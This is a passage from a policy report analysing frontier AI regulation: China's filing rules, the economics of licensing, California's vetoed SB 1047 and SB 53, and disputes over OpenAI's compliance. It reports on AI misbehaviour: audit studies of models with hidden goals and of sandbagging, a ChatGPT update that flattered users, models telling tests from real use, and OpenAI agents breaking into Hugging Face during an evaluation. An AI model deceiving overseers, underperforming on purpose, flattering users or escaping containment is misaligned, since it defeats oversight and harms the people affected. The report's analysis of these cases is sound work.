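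Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two accounts. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only need to register their security assessments, while the China analyst Matt Sheehan found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like a licence. Whatever its official name, the requirement is very like a licence, because a company needs the state's acceptance to operate lawfully and can be penalised for skipping the process. A national campaign in 2025 included unfiled models among its first targets, and local penalties fell mainly on failures to control content or file, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year.

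The provider assesses its own service and submits the report. The rules are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which TC260, a national standards committee, issued in 2024. They cover training data, supply chain security, and the model's answers, including those about China's political system and history. A newer national standard has similar numerical tests. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it should refuse.

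These pass marks would be far too low for catastrophic risks. A regulator can tolerate a model that gives a forbidden answer about history 5% of the time, but a model that answered 5% of questions about making a nerve agent would be a disaster. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, but its measurable tests mostly concern content. The Interim Measures also exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so neither training nor internal use requires a filing. China's experience shows that a government can screen more than a thousand services before release without stopping its AI industry, but it provides little evidence that officials can recognise a catastrophically dangerous model.

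### How much a test can catch

As an illustration, suppose a licensing authority tests 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. It therefore stops 6 dangerous models and misses 4, but also blocks about 50 of the 990 safe models. Only about one in nine of the blocked models is dangerous, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

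Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do. The authority blocks a little over eight safe models for each dangerous one it stops. If wrongly blocking a model costs society $100 million in lost benefits, licensing is worthwhile if the average dangerous model would do more than about $825 million of damage, leaving aside the cost of running the system. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the damage would have to exceed about $8.3 billion.

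Preventing six disasters out of ten is a considerable achievement if the harms are survivable, but almost worthless on the one-try view. If any one of the 10 dangerous models could end civilisation, and the test's errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is more than 99%. The test would have to catch about 99% of dangerous models to reduce that chance to below 10%. Someone who fears an irrecoverable failure therefore has to believe that the tests are very good, or that there are very few dangerous models, to be much reassured by licensing.

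A second test can help if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it is also as accurate as the first, and the authority blocks a model that fails either, the expected number of dangerous models missed falls from 4 to 1.6, but the number of safe models blocked rises to about 97. A second test that errs for the same reasons as the first adds nothing. The authority could also use the first test only to choose models for closer study, so a false alarm would delay a safe model by weeks instead of blocking it.

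Nobody knows the real detection rate for catastrophic risks, because there is no set of models known to be catastrophic to measure it on. Researchers can build substitutes for such models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. One small exercise proves little, but it supports the Risk Evaluation Act's requirement for access to both weights and training data.

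Examiners did worse in a harder exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They were asked to tell ordinary models from ones trained to hide some of their ability, and could not do so reliably. Extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, which made them look as though they had been trained to hide it. These problems correspond to the two errors in the screening example, missed dangers and false alarms.

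Developers also overlook problems they have no test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later said that its standard evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation before release specifically measured flattery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected.

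Testing before approval is still useful. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, that is good reason to act, because a model is unlikely to complete a difficult attack by accident. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety, especially when the model has an incentive to underperform or the testers have had little time. A sensible authority would therefore give more weight to alarming results than to reassuring ones, and would keep monitoring the models it had approved.

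### Incumbents, open models and delay

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Besides high prices, they feared that if thousands of products depended on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. They also doubted that governments could enforce licensing, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling.

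The charge that licensing would benefit incumbents is plausible, because a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily. Altman's support for licensing is consistent with that charge. The size of the effect depends on the threshold at which a licence is required. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each chip, the earlier example of a training run that reaches 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million. A $5 million application would add 9% to that bill, which is a burden but unlikely to be what keeps a rival out. As computing gets cheaper, that percentage will grow unless the legislature raises the threshold or subsidises small applicants, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest.

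Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, may be harder to prevent. Developers employ many of the people who understand these models, and an official who hopes to work for one later has reason to go easy on it. Anderljung and colleagues recommend independent experts, a waiting period before officials can take such jobs, and rules that give other interest groups a voice. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley, by then arguing for liability, told a hearing in September 2026 that AI companies should not write the regulations that govern them. Moving decisions to courts reduces the risk of capture, because no single judge deals with the same companies year after year, but it means waiting until harm has occurred.

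Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the strongest case for requiring approval before release, but also the hardest place to enforce it. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model. Revoking a licence therefore achieves little, and officials have to act before release. The Risk Evaluation Act accordingly treats an open-source release as deployment. It also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, which might require a small firm that adapts a large open model to join the federal programme. An American licence cannot prevent a foreign developer from publishing its weights worldwide, so it would mainly restrict domestic developers unless other countries adopted similar rules. That is a serious weakness for dangers that need only one available copy, such as help with a biological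 weapon.

Delay can harm safety as well as business. The Food and Drug Administration usually aims to decide on a new drug application in about ten months, by which time a frontier model may be out of date. If every fix also needed approval, users would have to keep using a vulnerable version while officials reviewed the improved one. A statute can partly address these problems by exempting urgent fixes and setting a deadline for decisions, but it must also specify what happens if the deadline is missed. Automatic approval protects developers from slow officials, but an understaffed authority would then approve models without examining them.

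### The First Amendment and the company's own use

American courts are suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone can speak or publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and that a court must be able to decide promptly. If publishing model weights counts as speech, a law that makes developers prove safety first would be hard to defend. *Bernstein v. United States* offers some support for treating it as speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in that case that licensing rules for the export of encryption software were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing source code. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the case ended without a ruling on that point.

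A government defending an AI licence would answer that it is regulating what a machine can do, such as hack into a power station, and not the ideas it expresses. That argument looks stronger for a licence to train a model or operate a hacking agent than for a ban on publishing weights. It would be very weak for a licence that checked a model's political answers, as China's does. Courts have not settled the question, but drafters can improve a licence's chances of surviving a challenge by defining the danger narrowly and providing quick judicial review.

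If a regulator demands weights and code, developers will claim them as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property but allowed the government to require pesticide data as a condition of registration, provided that the company knew the terms when it submitted the data. A testing programme could probably rely on this ruling, though leaked weights would do more damage than leaked pesticide data. An authority that collected every frontier model would also be a very attractive target for spies.

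A rule that requires approval only before release also does not govern how a developer uses a model inside the company, and better tests cannot fix this. The Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and its ban applies only to release. A company could therefore let its own engineers use its most capable model without ever needing permission. The Act's duties to join the programme and supply information seem to begin earlier, because its definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to start a training run.

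The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, which a release licence doesn't regulate. A training or developer licence could set rules for containment and require the developer to stop if a model tried to escape. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend even internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Requiring advance permission for internal use would be much more intrusive, since engineers constantly run new versions of a model and an official could not approve each one. A workable licence would more likely require approval at a few points, such as before a much larger training run or before a model first gets internet access.

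## A duty of care before release: California's vetoed SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have placed duties on frontier developers before training and before release without making them ask for permission. The legislature passed it that August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Tech Policy Press. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No court interpreted it, so its likely effects have to be inferred from the text.

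### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

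SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it met both tests, and the cost test could easily be the harder one to meet. The bill would not have covered the $56 million training run in the earlier example. At the same price for computing, spending $100 million would have taken about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing halved, that figure would double, and the agency could not lower it.

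The bill's duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the act would be a crime when committed by a person intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. Other grave harms of comparable severity were included too. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

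The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a model that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have triggered the law. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the exception would not cover a model that synthesised obscure virology papers into a way to make and release a bioweapon.

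### The developer's duties

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training and every copy of the model it controlled.

The developer then needed a written safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, account for later modifications, and decide when to shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

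The bill also required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. The bill barred the use or release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, but did not define "unreasonable".

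This ban would have covered much internal use. A developer would have had to complete the assessment before its engineers used a new model to write commercial software. It probably would also have had to do so before its researchers used the model to help develop the next one, because the exemption covered only training and evaluating the model itself. The ban in Hawley and Blumenthal's later Risk Evaluation Act is much narrower.

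A court would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No factor was conclusive, but developers would have known roughly what a court would look for, which would have reduced the legal uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues warned about. However, the comparison with other developers would have allowed a company to defend a weak protocol if every other company's was weak too.

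From January 2026, the bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents. Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to Newsom that developers would have to undergo the audit but would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking these rules. It also protected those who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the developer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained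 monthly updates.

Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would also have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' work. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

### Why it was not a licence

The bill would not have required official approval for a training run, a model or a release. Its nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved only the agency's compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance.

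The developer would have assessed its own model, then had up to 30 days after first using or releasing it to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, including the outcome of the assessment. On the day of release, the Attorney General might therefore have read the developer's testing plan without knowing the results. A whistleblower or an incident report might have warned the state sooner.

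If the Attorney General had learned of a danger in time, they could have asked a court for an injunction to stop the release, but the state would have had to prove its case. In a doubtful case like that of Claude Opus 4, the company could have released the model with safeguards if it judged the remaining risk reasonable, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

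The Attorney General could also seek civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. These penalties were available only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing for training would have faced at most $20 million for a first violation. The minimum fine in the Risk Evaluation Act would add up to more than that in three weeks.

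Damages could have been much larger, because the Attorney General could have recovered both ordinary and punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. Courts could also have made affiliated companies pay if a group had structured itself to avoid liability. This would have stopped a rich parent company from using a poor subsidiary to avoid paying, but it would not have helped if the whole group lacked the assets to pay. The bill gave victims no new right to sue over a developer's safety failures, so they would still have relied on tort law.

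### What the amendments changed

An early version of the bill let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining, before training, that a planned model would not have hazardous capabilities. By April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* called this a "limited duty exemption". It relied on a forecast that no developer could make with much confidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that Wiener dropped the exemption in June and added yearly audits. Every covered model then needed a protocol.

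The largest changes came on 15 August, when the bill lost its proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Under the July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers would have had to send the division their protocols and yearly certificates of compliance. The division would have published summaries of its findings, advised the Attorney General on violations and charged fees to cover its costs. It could not have refused permission for a model, but its staff would have routinely read developers' plans, whereas a busy Attorney General's office might look at them closely only after something had gone wrong. Removing the division therefore made early intervention less likely, although the Attorney General kept the power to intervene.

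The August amendments would have left developers without a dedicated regulator. They moved some of the division's work to the Government Operations Agency, which could have issued binding rules for auditors, whereas the division could only have offered guidance. They also moved the first compulsory outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

The July version required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In August, Wiener replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement, which Calvin said would still come under existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. The timing stayed the same, because the certificate had also been due up to 30 days after release. The change reduced what an executive personally risked by signing. (An honest mistake would not have been perjury under the earlier version either, since perjury requires a person to lie knowingly.)

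The amendments are best known for restricting lawsuits before harm. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes them as focusing liability on events after they have happened, which is accurate for civil penalties. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General seek these penalties for any violation, even a harmless one such as failing to write a proper protocol. Under the final bill, that failure carried no penalty unless it led to harm or an imminent risk.

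The rules on injunctions changed in the opposite direction. The July text let courts order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text removed this condition, along with the references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin explained that California's general law on injunctions would apply instead, which requires a plaintiff to show a threat of irreparable injury. Anthropic still regarded this as a form of enforcement before harm and worried that the state might overuse it. The final bill therefore let the Attorney General seek injunctions before harm occurred, but removed the routine fines that would have made developers keep their paperwork in order.

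Wiener also changed the legal standard. Instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing models that would. A developer that runs every test its competitors use and finds no problems has probably taken reasonable care, even if its researchers do not understand why the model behaves as it does, but it might struggle to give reasonable assurance. The new standard put more weight on the developer's effort than on the safety of the result, as courts already do in negligence cases. The change did not apply to the bar on release, which still depended on the risk from the model.

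One August change made the bill's pre-release controls stricter. The July version's prohibition covered only commercial or public use, and the final version extended it to the internal uses described above.

### Supporters and opponents

Some supporters liked the bill because it was mild. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it the "bare minimum". They pointed out that it required no licence, relied on companies to assess themselves and did not impose strict liability for a catastrophe. They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not object to being accountable for them. This argument overlooks the money a company can spend documenting precautions against a danger that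 doesn't exist. It works better against the claim that the bill would ruin the industry, since large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily.

Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In July, it offered support only if Wiener replaced detailed rules enforced before harm occurred with a system that deterred developers by holding them responsible for catastrophes. By 21 August, it thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies knew better than most others which safety practices worked, so the law should reward good outcomes and let the companies choose their methods. But he also wanted the law to require companies to publish their safety protocols, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocols. He thought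 more prescriptive rules might make sense once the industry had settled on good practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, telling Wiener that it supported regulation at the federal level (OpenAI, 2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, as quoted in Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive had already recommended a federal licensing agency the year before, but Congress had passed no such law, and Amodei doubted that it would act in time. Bengio and colleagues responded to the warning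 about departures that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A company that left the state would therefore still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to reject the bill. In their letter of 15 August, they called the concerns behind it hypothetical, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter to the Assembly speaker that the amendments had improved the bill, but said substantial problems remained.

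The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng made more specific objections. In a Fortune article that August, Li argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models and discourage companies from sharing open models, which universities and small firms depend on. Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought it wrong to blame the motor's maker for the bomb.

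### Open models and start-ups

The bill's text addresses some of these fears. It did not require developers of open-weight models to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, because the final definition of a shutdown covered only models under the developer's control. The July wording was looser, so critics who raised this in early August had some reason to worry. A university or start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model was not a developer under the bill and had none of a developer's duties.

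Li's objection was stronger when applied to the company that published the original model. In its protocol, the company had to consider what others might do with the model after release, including removing its safeguards, which can cost very little once they have the weights. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon and only its safeguards prevented this, publishing its weights could have created an unreasonable risk. The company might then have had to keep the weights private, or remove the dangerous knowledge before publishing them. For models this capable, the bill would have restricted open release. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much harm one expects from freely available copies.

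The wording also contained a loophole, probably by accident. The bill made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", but the August amendments counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that a criminal had fine-tuned for $10,000 was not a derivative. A defendant would certainly have raised this point, though the Attorney General could have answered that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

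The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and unnecessarily obstruct a competitive industry. For most start-ups, any such effect would have been indirect. A company building a medical product on someone else's model would have had no duties as a developer, but it might have lost access to an open model if a larger company decided not to publish it. Because the bill had no revenue test, the few well-funded start-ups that spend more than $100 million on training a model would have had the same duties as Google.

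### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He was right that the thresholds would have missed some dangerous models, and the fixed $100 million test would have missed more as computing became cheaper. But this is a reason to add dangerous small models to the law, not to exempt the large ones. Covering smaller models would also have placed duties on the start-ups that other opponents wanted to protect.

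Newsom later accepted a compute threshold in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Like SB 1047, it uses 10^26 operations. After the veto, he had convened a working group on frontier AI, co-led by Li, as background to the bill that became SB 53. The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, accepted thresholds but advised lawmakers to keep them adjustable. SB 1047 partly met that advice, since it would have let the agency change the number of operations but not replace compute with a better measure.

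The warning about false security applies more strongly to the bill's reliance on developers' own tests. A developer could have published a detailed protocol, followed it faithfully and still missed a dangerous ability. An auditor could have confirmed that the developer had run its tests without knowing whether they were good enough. Newsom did not make this argument, and it would apply at least as strongly to a law that only required developers to publish their plans.

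He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This resembles Ng's objection. But a customer who used a covered model to summarise emails would have had no extra duties, because the bill addressed critical harm and placed its main duties on the developer. Ng's motor is also a poor comparison for an AI agent, which can carry out a cyberattack itself. The same model may summarise emails for one user and look for flaws in a power company's software for another, so a developer cannot know before release that every setting will be low-risk.

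Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any law to rest on better evidence about where AI was heading. This was reasonable on the many-try view, since waiting a year or two would give legislators more facts. It would be reasonable on the one-try view only if the decisive failure was unlikely to come before the next bill.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible but unclear from the bill's text. The bar on use and release exempted "reasonable evaluation". The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but a court might have decided that an evaluation with such weak containment was not reasonable. The duties that began before training would have applied either way. But they concerned the risk of critical harm, so the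 Attorney General would have had to show that the same containment failure could have led to something far worse than a break-in at one company.

Calvin told Mission Local that, under the bill, the state could have started setting up compulsory audits before the attack. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still wanted federal regulation. He blamed the attack on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, and wanted an AI safety institute to regulate it.

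## Published safety plans: California's SB 53

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a second frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't bar anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The state can seek a penalty from any developer that breaks its framework or misleads people about it.

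### How a published plan could change what a developer does

Most leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American companies promised world leaders at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that they would follow these frameworks. But no AI statute obliged them to keep the promise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn such voluntary commitments into public accountability.

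Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to withholding any model that scores above a set level until a particular safeguard works. SB 53 requires the developer to publish that commitment and follow it. If the safeguard is late and the sales team wants to release the model anyway, the safety staff can argue that the release would be illegal, and an employee can report the company if it goes ahead. Outsiders can compare the framework with the report the developer must publish at release, and the Attorney General can sue over a breach before the model has hurt anyone.

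Because no official has to decide what a good framework contains, the law can keep working as the technology changes. But it requires little more of developers than what they commit to in their own frameworks.

### From the veto to the signature

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June 2025. They proposed an approach they called "trust but verify", in which the state draws on companies' expertise but has independent ways to check their safety claims. They thought this had worked in consumer products and energy. They proposed to make the industry less secretive mainly through whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public information. They did not argue for or against any bill.

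SB 53 covers whistleblowers and public information but does much less about third-party evaluation. Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire an auditor, which SB 1047 would have required. Wiener said in February 2026 that an audit requirement might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

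Earlier drafts of SB 53 would also have let the Attorney General update its definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him saying it "does a little, not enough".

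### What developers have had to do since January 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It drops SB 1047's test based on the cost of computing. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that raises billions from investors and trains an enormous model, but has little revenue, therefore has only the lighter duties.

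A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets two tests, one for the scale of harm and one for the model's behaviour. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the two tests as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is.

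A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

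A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years.

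SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, which runs California's disaster response, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries, but they give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company can use yet. SB 53 does not let the office reject an assessment or suspend a model, so it would have to rely on another law to act on an alarming summary.

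The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Under SB 53, an engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

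The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers break the law if they publish no transparency report, though they do not face this penalty.

| Instrument | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release bar | No release, and no use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
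| Shutdown | Ability to shut down every copy under the developer's control, in place before training | None |
| Audit | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Disclosure | Redacted safety protocol and audit report made public; statement of compliance to the Attorney General | Framework and release reports made public; confidential summaries of internal-use risk to the state |
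| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat violations, generally only after harm or an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect, because a large developer can be liable straight away for a missing or inadequate framework. This is an important improvement for a law that depends on documents, although a $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned.

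### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model OpenAI launched that it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on known flaws in web applications, and longer attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI said these results did not prove that the model had reached the High level, but it was taking precautions because it could not rule this out.

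Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework, and therefore SB 53. It said the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had not found such autonomy, and its internal safety advisers agreed. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range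 autonomy and was relying on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

A model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do damage by itself, so it's reasonable to connect these safeguards to autonomy. But compliance with SB 53 depends on whether the company did what its framework required. OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the system card published with the model, so outsiders could not question it before the release. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the framework first, which SB 53 would have allowed.

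The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty or public finding appears to have followed. The same safeguards came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models in that attack clearly did have long-range autonomy. OpenAI's defence is therefore much harder to use for those models, but this doesn't settle whether the company broke its framework in February.

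According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the July attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, so it would need 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. It also wants the court to change how OpenAI operates and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty.

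Published promises may still matter in that case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

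Anyone can easily tell when a developer breaks a promise to hold back any model that scores above 50% on a named test. A breach is much harder to prove if the developer promised only to "take appropriate measures". Because SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their published frameworks, a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise less.

xAI's framework of August 2025 shows the problem. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that it ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If xAI made the same promise today, a similar release could lead to a penalty, and it could most easily protect itself by removing the number.

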